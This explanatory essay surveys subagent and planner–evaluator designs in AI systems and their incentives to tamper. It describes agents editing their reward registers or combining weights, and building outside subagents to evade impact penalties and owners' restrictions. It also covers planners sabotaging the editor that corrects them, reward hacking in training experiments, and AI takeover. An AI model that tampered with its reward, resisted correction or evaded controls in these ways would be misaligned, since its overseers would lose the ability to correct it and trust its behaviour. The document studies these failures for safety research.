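Suppose the cleaning robot contains two primed subagents. The floor subagent scores a predicted history from 0 to 1 by how clean the floor is over the day, and the paper subagent scores it by the share of papers sorted. Ordinary work gives them 0.8 and 0.6. If overwriting the reward register takes a tenth of the working day, the scores fall to 0.72 and 0.54, so both subagents prefer to leave it alone. Neither scoring function refers to the register, so a higher number there does not offset the lost time.

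This is Dewey's argument applied to each subagent, and it needs the same premises. Each subagent must score futures with its current utility function and correctly infer the state of the floor or the papers from the history. Dividing the robot into subagents adds no further protection. A subagent whose objective was the sum of future rewards would still have an incentive to seize the register.

### One agent for each utility function

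In the discussion of *universal agents and utility functions*, Mennen's fourth agent foresees how its later selves will choose. Mennen described it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game with one another.

In the two-step game from that discussion, the earlier and later selves both choose B and get 1 each. They could do better with a binding agreement to choose A first and toss a coin for the second choice. Each would then have an even chance of 10 or −1, for an average of 4.5. But by the time of the toss, the later self is in control and prefers B whatever the coin shows. Mennen's agent foresees this, so it chooses B at the first step.

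Mennen's players take turns, and each has full control during its turn. In a committee, all the members are present in every cycle, so the designers need a rule for combining their preferences.

Dewey's pool of candidate utility functions can be read as a committee in which each candidate's weight is its probability. The value learner treats the candidates as competing hypotheses about what its owner wants, so evidence for one lowers the weight of the others. But a subagent with a fixed objective represents something that matters in its own right. For example, an owner who wants both clean floors and sorted papers has no reason to remove the floor subagent after asking for the papers to be sorted.

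The two readings lead to different behaviour. With permanently even weights, the household robot would always guess instead of asking its owner. If the candidates could act separately, each would gain by influencing the evidence. The floor candidate, for example, would gain by getting the owner to say "floors", whatever the owner actually wanted. Dewey's design avoids this contest because a single planner maximises the candidates' weighted average.

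### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest combining rule gives each subagent $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the weighted scores. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the standard way to combine utilities in welfare economics and game theory. A central planner that uses the rule values a plan $p$ at

$$V(p)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[U_i(h)\mid p]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,U_i(h)\,\Big|\;p\Big]$$

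The two sides are equal because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The bracket on the right assigns one number to each history, so it is a utility function, which we can call $W(h)$. The planner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with utility function $W$, and Dewey's argument against rewriting $U$ also applies to the weights.

A subagent's influence depends on both its weight and the scale of its scores. If the floor subagent scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, it would have a hundred times as much influence at the same weight.

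In a constructed example, the robot keeps its two weights in a file it can edit. If it sets the paper subagent's weight to 1 and the floor subagent's to 0, it will sort papers from then on and neglect the floor.

| Plan | Floor subagent | Paper subagent | Central planner, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | **0.8** | 0.6 | **0.7** |
| Overwrite the reward register | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
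| Edit the weights | 0.1 | **1** | 0.55 |

The central planner refuses to edit the weights because the result scores 0.55 under its current weights. If a programmer mistakenly had the planner use the weights it would have after the edit, the result would score 1, and the planner would accept the edit for the same reason that a hedonistic agent installs a function that always returns 1.

The argument also holds for unequal weights. If the floor's weight were below 4/11, or about 0.36, the planner would value a day of sorting papers more than honest work, but it could sort papers without editing anything. The robot can already do anything it could do after the edit, so editing gives the planner no advantage unless the change saves effort or other people respond to it.

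The same holds for other fixed rules that a central planner applies to whole histories. A cautious designer might define $W(h)$ as the lower of the two scores. If the scores in the table were certain, honest work would be worth 0.6 and editing the weights 0.1. In all these designs, the subagents are terms in one utility function, and none can act without the others.

### Subagents that act separately

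Suppose instead that each subagent controls the robot for part of the day, and the weights determine how long. When the paper subagent has control, it compares its own scores of 0.6 and 1 and edits the file. It does this without seizing a reward or changing its objective. Dewey's argument gives it a reason to protect its utility function, but the weights are not part of that function. They are part of the world, and it can alter them to get more papers sorted.

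The combining rule is therefore a target for tampering, much as the register is for a reward maximiser. An agent can further its objective by changing either one, and this can be easier than doing the work. The robot could leave the floor dirty even if its owners had carefully checked both utility functions and found nothing wrong with either.

Suppose the floor subagent could also edit the weights in its own favour, which would give it a score of 1 and the paper subagent 0.1. If both try, and each has an even chance of prevailing, each has an expected score of $(1+0.1)/2=0.55$, which is less than the 0.8 and 0.6 they get from honest work. Both would therefore do better under an enforced ban on editing, although each would do better still if the ban applied only to the other.

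A veto is one such ban. If both subagents must consent to any change to the weights, the floor subagent blocks the paper subagent's edit, which would lower the floor subagent's score from 0.8 to 0.1. This works only if the subagents cannot get around the veto. With write access, the paper subagent could directly edit the file that holds the weights, or the program that counts the votes, which is also stored in a file.

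### Incomplete preferences

The veto committee comes from John Wentworth, who used it for a different purpose in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He wanted to describe agents with incomplete preferences, which prefer neither option in some pairs. His example is an agent that most likes pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms, and least likes plain cheese. It won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would be willing to make either swap if it were free.

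Two subagents reproduce this behaviour. One wants pepperoni and ignores mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and ignores pepperoni. The committee moves from its current option $x$ to another option $y$ only if no member loses:

$$U_i(y)\ge U_i(x)\quad\text{for every member } i$$

Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences aren't circular. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. This result describes only behaviour, so an agent that behaves like a committee need not contain separate parts.

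The committee can also describe preferences that depend on how the agent reached its present state. Wentworth's main example is a financial market whose traders exchange goods only when nobody loses. The order of their trades affects each trader's wealth, so traders in two markets with the same prices may later trade differently.

### The price of a veto

The cleaning robot's committee depends on history in the same way. The veto blocked the edit because honest work was already under way. The outcome changes if the robot starts idle, which both subagents score at 0, and the first proposal is to edit the weights. Both accept the edit, because it scores 0.1 for the floor subagent and 1 for the paper subagent. The paper subagent then vetoes a later proposal to do honest work, because its score would fall from 1 to 0.6. The floor subagent would have rejected the edit if it had expected that proposal,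 but the rule as written compares only the current and proposed options.

A veto therefore protects bad arrangements as well as good ones, and it can prevent the owners from correcting the robot. If they wanted more cleaning and proposed weights that would give the subagents 0.9 and 0.5, the paper subagent would veto the change. Larger committees are even slower to change. If each of ten members independently approves half of all proposals, only one proposal in 1,024 will pass.

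Deadlock can even leave every member worse off. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), in which Wentworth withdrew his earlier view that such a committee wastes nothing, gives an example with two people, John and David, who share a pizza:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

At random times, somebody offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and either of them can veto the trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices if equal utility means no preference, because anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni must have a higher utility than mushroom.

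They can do better by agreeing beforehand to give up some of their vetoes at random, with the probabilities set so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose the agreement turns mushroom into anchovy in 10% of cases and anchovy into pepperoni in another 10%. John loses 0.1 from the first change and gains 0.2 from the second, while David gains 0.2 and loses 0.1. The net effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni in 10% of cases, which leaves each of them 0.1 better off on average.

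*Why Not Subagents?* argues that members have a reason to keep making such agreements until the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. The committee would then have the protection that the fixed weighted sum gives, provided no member could later break the agreement.

The argument is informal and assumes that John and David plan ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they vote on an offer, and that they have the same beliefs about which offers will come. In practice, the drawbacks of an agreement may outweigh its benefits, and members who hide what they want may fail to reach one. A reply to the post objects that the post considers only a "myopic veto rule", under which an agent turns down any offer that one of its utility functions ranks below its current option. The reply accepts that this rule can waste opportunities, but denies that every agent that avoids the waste must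 be maximising a utility function.

How often a committee deadlocks also depends on whether there are outcomes that suit everyone. Lee and colleagues study this in a model where each agent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome is $\log P_i$, so it favours whatever it considers likely. They chose this utility because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. Adding the weighted utilities and converting the result back into probabilities gives the combined agent

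$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}$$

where the weights sum to 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution.

Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, two members with different distributions can never both benefit. With three or more outcomes, they sometimes can. Suppose the floor subagent assigns probability 0.7 to a day when both jobs get done, 0.299 to a day when only the floor does, and 0.001 to a day when only the papers do. The paper subagent swaps the last two probabilities. With equal weights, the combined agent raises the probability that both jobs get done to about 0.95, and each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. The probability of the outcome each subagent likes least also rises, from 0.1% to about 2.4%, but the better chance of getting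 both jobs done outweighs this.

Even with three outcomes, some groups have no set of positive weights that benefits every member. The model also ties an agent's preferences to its predictions. This is natural for a language model but not for the cleaning robot, whose utility functions are separate from its world model.

### Building an agent outside the committee

If the other subagents veto a subagent's plans, it might build a machine outside the committee, where the veto would not apply. The paper subagent, for example, could use its part of the day to build a small paper-sorting machine. If this took no time from cleaning, the floor subagent would have no reason to object, unless it foresaw that the machine might later interfere with the cleaning or edit the weights.

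A single agent can escape in the same way. Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, describes building a powerful outside subagent as a way to achieve many of the goals an AI could have. Building one also gets round many restrictions. For example, if the owners forbid the cleaning robot to enter the study, the robot can build a machine that enters it instead.

Banning subagents requires defining them, and Armstrong expects the AI to exploit any gap in the definition. For example, designers might test for subagents by asking whether the AI's influence would continue if the AI stopped. The AI would then have a reason to build powerful subagents that would undo their own work if the AI was destroyed.

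Armstrong considered measuring how much information the built machine processes. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals the rest. An announcement will reveal the right door, but the AI will be asleep by then. If it builds a robot that opens a door at random, the robot has a 1% chance of success. A robot that listens to the announcement always succeeds, and this difference shows that it is doing some of an agent's work. But a robot with a strong enough weapon could get past a guard without making any clever decisions, and Armstrong thought the definition would probably fail without some further idea.

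Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows in detail how an agent could escape one kind of restriction. An impact penalty lowers an agent's score for changing the world too much. In the version he examines, the penalty depends on how much the agent's own power increases. The agent moves around a grid and wants somebody to reach a blue button. Its power is measured by how quickly it could get a robot onto a red button. If the red button is $d$ steps away, its power is $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It starts eight steps away, so the penalty is

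$$\max(0,\;\gamma^{d}-\gamma^{8})$$

The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent one step from the red button would incur a penalty of $0.9-0.43=0.47$. It could avoid this by taking a long detour, or it could stay where it was and assemble a second robot to take the short route. The agent itself would then still be eight steps from the red button, so the penalty would be zero.

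For this to work, the agent has to give up some control. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed in one step, and its measured power would rise, so it programs the second robot to ignore such orders. One possible fix is to add the second robot's power to the penalty, but Armstrong points out that the agent could roll a boulder along the same route. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning towards the red button, just as the program keeps the robot from turning, so it is hard to say why the penalty should count only one of them.

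In a comment on a related post, Armstrong calls identifying subagents in general an unsolved problem and says he feels it is unsolvable. A restriction can avoid the problem by referring to the world instead of the agent. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that an agent can't get round such a penalty by building a subagent if the penalty compares the world with how it would have been had the agent done nothing. The cleaning robot's owners could likewise penalise any disturbance in the study, whoever or whatever causes it.

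Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar problem for an agent's internal parts. They say an agent like Emmy must either reason without creating intelligent subsystems or keep those subsystems weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals. Mennen, commenting on Armstrong's 2016 post, suspected that preventing a superintelligent AI from building subagents would be much harder than designing controls it has no reason to evade. Armstrong agreed, but still thought the problem worth some attention. A central planner has no reason to evade controls if its utility function gives a low value to any disturbance in the study, because a disturbance lowers its score whether the robot or a machine it built goes in.

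## Separating the planner from the evaluator

In a committee, every subagent scores the system's plans by its own objective. Designers can also divide the work so that one part plans for a given objective and another part sets that objective or judges the results. Dewey's agent is the simplest case, because its planner applies a function its designers wrote in advance. When nobody can write that function, something else has to supply the objective, and the planner may try to manipulate it.

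### A planner and an editor

Byrnes's brain-like system, in which credit assignment attaches value to thoughts, has two such parts. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he describes it as an agent with desires and "a little demon that manipulates the desires of that agent". In plainer terms, the agent is a planner and the demon is an editor. They work in a cycle:

1. The planner learns a world model from its actions and observations.
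2. It imagines possible plans and scores each with a value function, a learned estimate of the reward that the plan will bring. It carries out the plan with the highest score.
3. The reward function, which the planner did not write and cannot consult in advance, produces a reward for what happened.
4. The editor compares this reward with the planner's estimate and changes the value function to reduce the difference.

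A simple version of the last step changes the value $v(c)$ of whichever concept $c$ the planner was considering when the reward $r$ arrived:

$$v(c)\leftarrow v(c)+\alpha\,\big(r-v(c)\big)$$

In Byrnes's example, the planner gives a scenario 10 points and then receives a reward of −5. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, the editor lowers the value from 10 to 8.5. The editor follows rules of thumb without any understanding of the world or the concept, so it will sometimes change the value of the wrong concept.

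Byrnes regards the two parts together as a reward-maximising agent, because the editor keeps adjusting the value function towards the reward. The planner alone pursues whatever it currently values, which may be unrelated to reward.

The planner could come to value the reward signal if the editor credited that concept for the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot learns early on that clean floors bring a reward of 0.8, and values them at 0.8. It later discovers that its register holds 0.8 at the same moments. The value of clean floors already matches the reward, so the editor has nothing to correct and the register gains no value. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Timing also helps keep the register from gaining value if the editor mainly credits whatever comes just before the reward, but a bias towards concepts that depend simply on sensory input might favour the register.

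Finders keepers protects the robot only while rewards coincide with clean floors. If a camera fault produces a reward of 1 for a dirty floor, the editor again has a difference to correct and may credit the register.

### Byrnes and Demski on Dewey's framework

In a written exchange with Byrnes, Demski argued that the planner should have direct access to the program that calculates reward. The planner could then run imagined futures through that program, as Dewey's agent does with $U$. Demski expected a learned reward function to cause trouble, but he expected trouble from a handwritten one too.

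Byrnes replied that direct access is impossible when the reward depends on something hard to predict, such as whether a person will be pleased. He still thought his design belonged to the observation-utility family. The planner judges plans by its current value function, which serves as a utility function, and the editor resembles an outsider who occasionally rewrites that function. The planner therefore has no automatic incentive to wirehead, though an edit could give it one.

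Demski found this reasonable but called the arrangement a mess. He couldn't see how to provide evidence that would eventually rule out the wireheading interpretation of the rewards, and he was reluctant to make rewards the only form of feedback.

Between edits, Byrnes's planner behaves like Dewey's agent, but Dewey's argument does not rule out harmful changes by the editor. The value function is a learned prediction of reward, so if the robot overwrites the register once by accident, it could still learn to do so deliberately.

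Byrnes uses Dewey's reasoning again in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), where he considers whether a system that values human flourishing would deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing. He compares the system to a person who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person wouldn't choose to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge this self-deception by their present values and reject it. A commenter observed that people deceive themselves in this way all the time.

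Such failures are possible in Byrnes's design because the editor's rules of thumb can leave the planner with inconsistent values. The planner may find a plan attractive when it thinks about one aspect and unattractive when it thinks about another. Dewey's $U$ gives each history a single score, so his agent cannot have this kind of conflict.

Demski suggested that a good value function should be accurate on average and never catastrophically wrong. Byrnes responded with a weaker requirement, for a planner that does nothing whenever its best option scores below zero. The value function could then misjudge many ordinary plans, as long as it gave every catastrophic plan a negative score. The planner would also need to be able to do useful work and have no motive to remove the do-nothing rule.

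### The planner's reason to block the editor

Once the planner understands the editor, it can predict how future edits will change its behaviour. It then has the same reason to resist them as Everitt and colleagues' TI-aware agent has to resist changes to its reward function. After such a change, that agent would do less of what its current reward function favours. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the editor by default as soon as it can.

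He considers three ways to prevent this. Designers could keep the planner from learning about its situation, protect the editor with computer security, or get the planner to endorse the editor's work. He thinks the third is most promising. A carefully chosen reward function might teach the planner to value undisturbed editing. If designers could find that concept in the world model, they might instead give it a very high value by hand.

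In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes adds that a planner can block edits without touching the editor, by avoiding whatever would trigger them. For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. A robot that valued clean floors could similarly avoid its register to keep that value from changing, which would please its owners. But a robot that valued scattering crumbs could also avoid situations in which the editor would correct it.

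He also thinks the default has exceptions, because people accept some changes to their desires. He would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would strongly object to gradually ceasing to love his children. An AI's other desires might similarly lead it to accept some edits.

Even if the planner never interfered, designers would still face Byrnes's Catch-22. Editing the planner's values too much would teach it to value tampering, while editing them too little would leave them dependent on what it happened to learn first. Those values might also stop making sense when the planner's concepts changed, as with the robot that lost its concept of a floor tile.

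Byrnes thinks switching off the editor after a fixed period would be too crude, because the system may learn the wrong value first. It could learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since getting caught immediately affects the other person's behaviour.

He suggests that designers could stop only certain edits. In his account of compassion, a person learns how to feel about others while they are physically present, and the brain stops revising this lesson when those others are absent. People therefore don't learn to mistreat absent friends merely because doing so goes unpunished. He offers this as part of an explanation of human behaviour and has no complete plan for building it into an AI.

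### Parts that need different signals

The planner and the editor share one reward signal. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes argues that a capable system will need several training signals. The title is a reply to *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and colleagues.

His first case is a bird that has to learn a song. The part of its brain that controls the notes should receive a higher reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food needs the opposite signal, because a bird that sings badly has more reason to practise. If $q$ is the quality of the song from 0 to 1, the two rewards might be

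$$r_{\text{notes}}=q\qquad\qquad r_{\text{practice}}=1-q$$

Adding the signals into one reward would give every song a reward of 1, so the bird would learn nothing. Rewarding improvement wouldn't work either, because a slow learner would get little reward for practising when it needed practice most. Byrnes reports that real songbirds use separate signals.

In the second case, a single signal corrupts perception. Ned, a camper, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If his whole brain adjusted to make such unpleasant events less likely, he would become less keen on camping, as intended. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound, and his visual system would become less likely to classify the moving shape as a spider.

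To avoid this, designers can train perception to predict observations accurately and use reward to train only the part that chooses actions. Byrnes credits Demski with describing this division as a defence against wishful thinking and wireheading. Designers also need to avoid training the evaluator on reward. If the cleaning robot's scoring program were trained to raise its own output, it would learn to return 1 every time, much as Africa and Ting's self-grading models did.

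The third case is an AI that designs solar panels and reports to a person. If its designing and reporting both serve the goal of a better panel, it may choose its words to manipulate the person. Byrnes proposes a separate signal for the part that chooses words, based only on how clearly and honestly it communicates, but he does not have a specific plan for producing that signal.

#### Conflicts between the parts

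Parts of an agent that get separate signals can work against each other. Byrnes knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem reacts as if it were dangerous, and he turns back. In an AI, the part designing the solar panel might try to deceive or hack the part that writes the reports.

Different goals don't always cause such conflict. Byrnes would be happy to own AlphaZero, a chess program, without wanting it to share his concern for world peace. That example works because AlphaZero is limited to playing chess. If it could pursue its goal by any available means, he would want it to share his goals. Byrnes would also leave his visual system as it is, because one that maximised his pleasure would give him false information.

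An AI may therefore be safest at the beginning and end of its training. At first, its planner is too incompetent to undermine the other parts. Later, if training goes well, the planner understands and endorses their separate roles. Byrnes calls the period in between the "Fraught Valley". Designers can shorten it by making the other parts harder to corrupt and by giving the planner good motives earlier, but he expects the process to be very difficult.

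#### Several assessments and one formula

Byrnes suggests a variation in which the editor trains dozens of separate assessments $f_j$ instead of one large value function. A short formula, which people can read, combines them:

$$V(p)=\sum_j w_j\,f_j(p)$$

For the cleaning robot, one assessment might estimate how clean a plan $p$ would leave the floor, and another how many papers it would sort. The owners could change the robot's priorities immediately by adjusting the weights $w_j$. Byrnes compares this adjustment with hunger, which raises the value of plans that a person expects to lead to food.

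This makes the robot easier to direct, but its weights are also easy to find. A planner that expected its owners to lower the weight on clean floors would have a reason to stop them.

### Three ways to prime the planner

A primed subagent has an objective before it starts to plan. Programming, earlier training and instruction store that objective in different places, so different events can change it:

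| Method | Where the objective is | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | In a function that the planner applies to predicted futures | A rewrite of the function |
| Earlier training | In the network's parameters | Further training |
| Instruction | In text given to a language model | Other instructions, or training that teaches the model to ignore the text |

Programming gives Dewey's argument its clearest application, but designers still have to write $U$.

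In Byrnes's 2023 plan, an AI first learns about the world. Designers then find a concept such as "human flourishing" in its network, give it a very high value by hand, and restrict later edits so that nothing can outweigh it. They don't need to define flourishing in code, but they may instead have found the network's concept of a person saying the words "human flourishing". Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this plan since 2023, mainly because concepts change as an AI learns.

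#### Training the objective in early

Turner and Demski's dispute about the order of training raises the possibility of giving a system an objective before it understands reward. This is difficult with a language model because it learns about rewards from ordinary text. Recent experiments instead test whether an objective introduced early persists through later training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose initial training included different text about AI but whose later training was the same. A model given extra text about well-behaved AI had a misalignment rate of 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Surprisingly, extra text about misaligned AI also led to a lower rate than unfiltered text, so a model does not simply adopt whatever behaviour its early training describes.

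*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with the early objective. Midtraining comes after a model's general training on text and before it learns its final tasks. The researchers gave models documents about a fictional dispatcher who assigns ships' crews to trade routes. In some documents the dispatcher follows a charter of rules, and in others it maximises profit.

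The models then learned from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model with charter midtraining followed the charter 90% of the time, and a model with profit midtraining chose profit 92% of the time. Early training had determined how the models generalised from the ambiguous examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model's adherence to the charter fell to 13%, and the second model's preference for profit fell to 46%. Yet the first model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so its owners couldn't have detected the change by asking about its values.

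Early training also had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced supervised examples. In a model that didn't write out its reasoning, charter midtraining made a difference of 34% after supervised training but only 8% after reinforcement learning. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing profit.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the later examples. Midtraining raised adherence to these clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so it helped, but not reliably. They caution that AI companies may use different methods.

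The two papers can both be right. In *Alignment Pretraining*, later training reduced misalignment, as the early text had, whereas in the 2% experiment it worked against the early objective. Reward hacking is like the 2% experiment, because flawed rewards repeatedly reinforce behaviour that the designers did not want.

#### Instructing a language model

Inoculation prompting uses instructions to limit what a model learns from flawed rewards. During training, the prompt explicitly permits or requests the undesired behaviour, and the designers remove that instruction before deploying the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this moves the triggers for bad behaviour out of normal use. The model should learn to cheat when told that cheating is acceptable, rather than in general.

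*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests this on arithmetic puzzles that a model can solve honestly or cheat on by altering the test file. Two models cheated almost every time during training when an extra instruction pointed to the loophole, but almost never once the experimenters removed the instruction.

Another method, evaluation-conditioned training, uses the prompt to tell the model who will judge its work. The evaluator described varies between training episodes, so the model must use the description to earn reward. Designers can later describe an evaluator that would be impractical to use in training, such as a person who spends 100,000 hours checking an answer. The method depends on the model generalising from weak evaluators to a much stronger one. The experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* are small and intended only as initial evidence.

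### A spillway for reward seeking

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed giving a model a desire for reward that is designed to be harmless. Training with flawed rewards is likely to strengthen some motive for reward hacking, so the designers choose that motive in advance. The proposal, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, compares this desire to the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam.

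The spillway motivation is a desire to score well on the current task. During training, the score is the reward. When people use the model, its developers promise it the maximum score whatever it does, so the desire should not influence the model's choices.

A constructed formula shows the intended effect. Suppose a model values a plan $p$ at

$$V(p)=A(p)+\lambda\,s(p)$$

where $A$ measures how well the plan serves the user, $s$ is the score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the spillway motivation. The model has a programming task with a faulty test, and $\lambda=3$. An honest solution has $A=1$ but fails the test, while copying the expected answers into the code has $A=0$ and passes:

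| Plan | In training | With the maximum score promised |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | $1+0=1$ | $1+3=\mathbf{4}$ |
| Copy the expected answers | $0+3=\mathbf{3}$ | $0+3=3$ |

The promise adds the same amount to every plan, so only $A$ affects the choice. Armstrong's compensation also works by making the outcomes equally valuable to the agent. But if training had reduced $A$ to zero for both plans, the model would have no reason to prefer the honest one. Redwood Research is uncertain whether the model's better motives would survive training.

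The design defines the score as what the developers' scoring rule would give the work, regardless of the number stored on any computer. This removes the model's motive to overwrite the stored number, just as a student who cares about deserving a good grade wouldn't be satisfied by altering the teacher's records. The design instead requires the model to trust its developers' promises and ignore offers of reward from anyone else.

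#### How it differs from inoculation

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions that accompany training, while spillway design changes the model's motives before reinforcement learning begins, for instance through documents and examples. Redwood thinks the two could work together.

It gives two reasons for using the second method. First, a model can learn to ignore an inoculation prompt that always recommends cheating, because it can earn the reward without reading the prompt. Second, if inoculation fails, the model may still associate cheating with worse behaviour, such as seeking power. A spillway is meant to replace that association with a harmless one, so a failure might do less damage.

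Making reward seeking acceptable could also encourage it. The model might start cheating earlier in training, and its better motives might do less to prevent it. A model that learned its skills while pursuing a score might also stop trying hard once it reached the maximum. Redwood lists these drawbacks and adds that the method would fail against cheating that had become a reflex, because a reflex doesn't depend on wanting a score.

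#### The first test

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a test with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model. Each programming problem included one incorrect test, so only cheating could earn the reward. The model first read documents about a fictional AI with a spillway motivation, then saw 200 examples of that AI cheating because it did not yet have its maximum score. After reinforcement learning, the experimenters promised the model the maximum score and gave it problems it had not seen in training:

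| Training method | Approximate rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that names the cheating method | 0% |

The researchers call the comparison unfair because the models with inoculation prompts had no preparatory training. The most successful prompt also requires designers to know in advance how a model will cheat, and with that knowledge they could often detect and penalise the cheating. The 200 spillway examples had the same limitation because they showed the type of cheating that the later training rewarded. A commenter on *Early-stage empirical work on spillway motivations* asked for a test of the examples without the documents, to show whether the documents made any difference.

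It is also doubtful that the model acquired the intended motive. When it did not have its maximum score, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have scored just as well. A model motivated both to help and to score well would have solved those problems honestly. The promise reduced cheating, but this may have been a learned response to its wording.

None of these training and prompting methods offers Dewey's guarantee, because they make certain behaviour more likely without establishing what the model uses to compare plans. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* says that meeting an AI's desires that take few resources to satisfy is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity might still take control.

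### Modules that acquire goals

Even a programmed utility function may not protect a system from wireheading if other parts of the system develop goals. Armstrong imagines an agent with five separate modules for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting results, evaluating those results and making the final decision. The evaluation module scores states of the world, so the agent as a whole appears safe.

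The decision module has to choose the plan with the highest score. Armstrong suggests that if it became much more capable, it might begin to pursue high scores as a goal. It could then act to make the evaluation module give inflated scores in future, including by rewiring that module. The agent would be wireheading even though its designers had given it a utility function over the world.

A reader asked why anyone would train the decision module to care about its future scores. If its task is to make the best choice now, it has no reason to alter how the evaluator will judge later choices. The reader also objected to Armstrong's suggestion that other modules might seek more computing power, because the evaluator would have to approve any plan to get it.

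Whether the first objection holds depends on how the designers build the decision module, as it does for the planner and evaluator in Dewey's agent. If they use reinforcement learning to train the module on the total of many future scores, the evaluator's output becomes a reward, and the module could gain by inflating it.

#### Unequal subsystems

*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) considers an agent with one subsystem whose goal is accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to create false beliefs than to succeed.

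The first subsystem could also cause trouble if it were too strong. Garrabrant suggested in reply to a reader that it might distort its beliefs slightly to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It could then make the world more predictable by destroying anything surprising. He thought this scenario was unrealistic and expected real failures to be messier.

Shah, an AI safety researcher, identified a simpler flaw in the example. The subsystem responsible for beliefs does not observe the agent's actions, even though observing them is the easiest way to tell that the agent has deceived itself.

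Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design should not rely on its parts being equally capable. They would prefer a unified system, but recognise that large tasks require smaller goals. An agent that builds houses may need a subsystem to build stairs, and that subsystem should value stairs only as part of a house. It also has to build good stairs rather than convince the rest of the agent that it has.

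They think this might be manageable when people design every subsystem, or when an AI deliberately creates a subgoal and knows how to delegate it safely. A primed subagent with a well-chosen objective might qualify. It is harder when a search through many possible programs finds one that works and happens to pursue its own goal. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests how training might produce several such goals. For example, an animal that has to fight or flee before it can judge a predator's speed might develop a separate planner for each response. These are conjectures with no experiment to support them.

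Testing alone cannot make such a program trustworthy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program must always output 1, and a single 0 would be catastrophic. Some programs of length $L$ output 1 for a very long time before their first 0. An engineer who could only watch the output would need to wait out the longest of these delays, which grows with $L$ faster than any computable function.

#### Limits on a subgoal

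Shah questioned the assumption that a subsystem will pursue its goal without limit. When he writes a blog post, for example, he concentrates on making it good and rarely thinks about his wider aims, but he doesn't keep perfecting every word forever. He suggested that a subgoal can come with a deadline, a restricted set of actions, or a rule to use only normal strategies. He might check an unfamiliar strategy against his overall goals before trying it.

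A stair-building subagent could be limited in the same way, with an hour to produce a drawing and no way to act except by submitting it. It then couldn't seize materials from the rest of the house, and it would have no later period in which extra power could help. Another commenter on *Subsystem Alignment* similarly argued that even a superhuman program could do little harm if it could only choose which items to show a user.

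A drawing can still contain a mistake that the house-building agent doesn't notice. If the subagent's objective is to have its drawing accepted, it may need only an hour to produce one that looks sound but has a weak staircase. The house-building agent would have to check whether the stairs could bear people's weight, and giving the subagent a deadline would not make that check easier.
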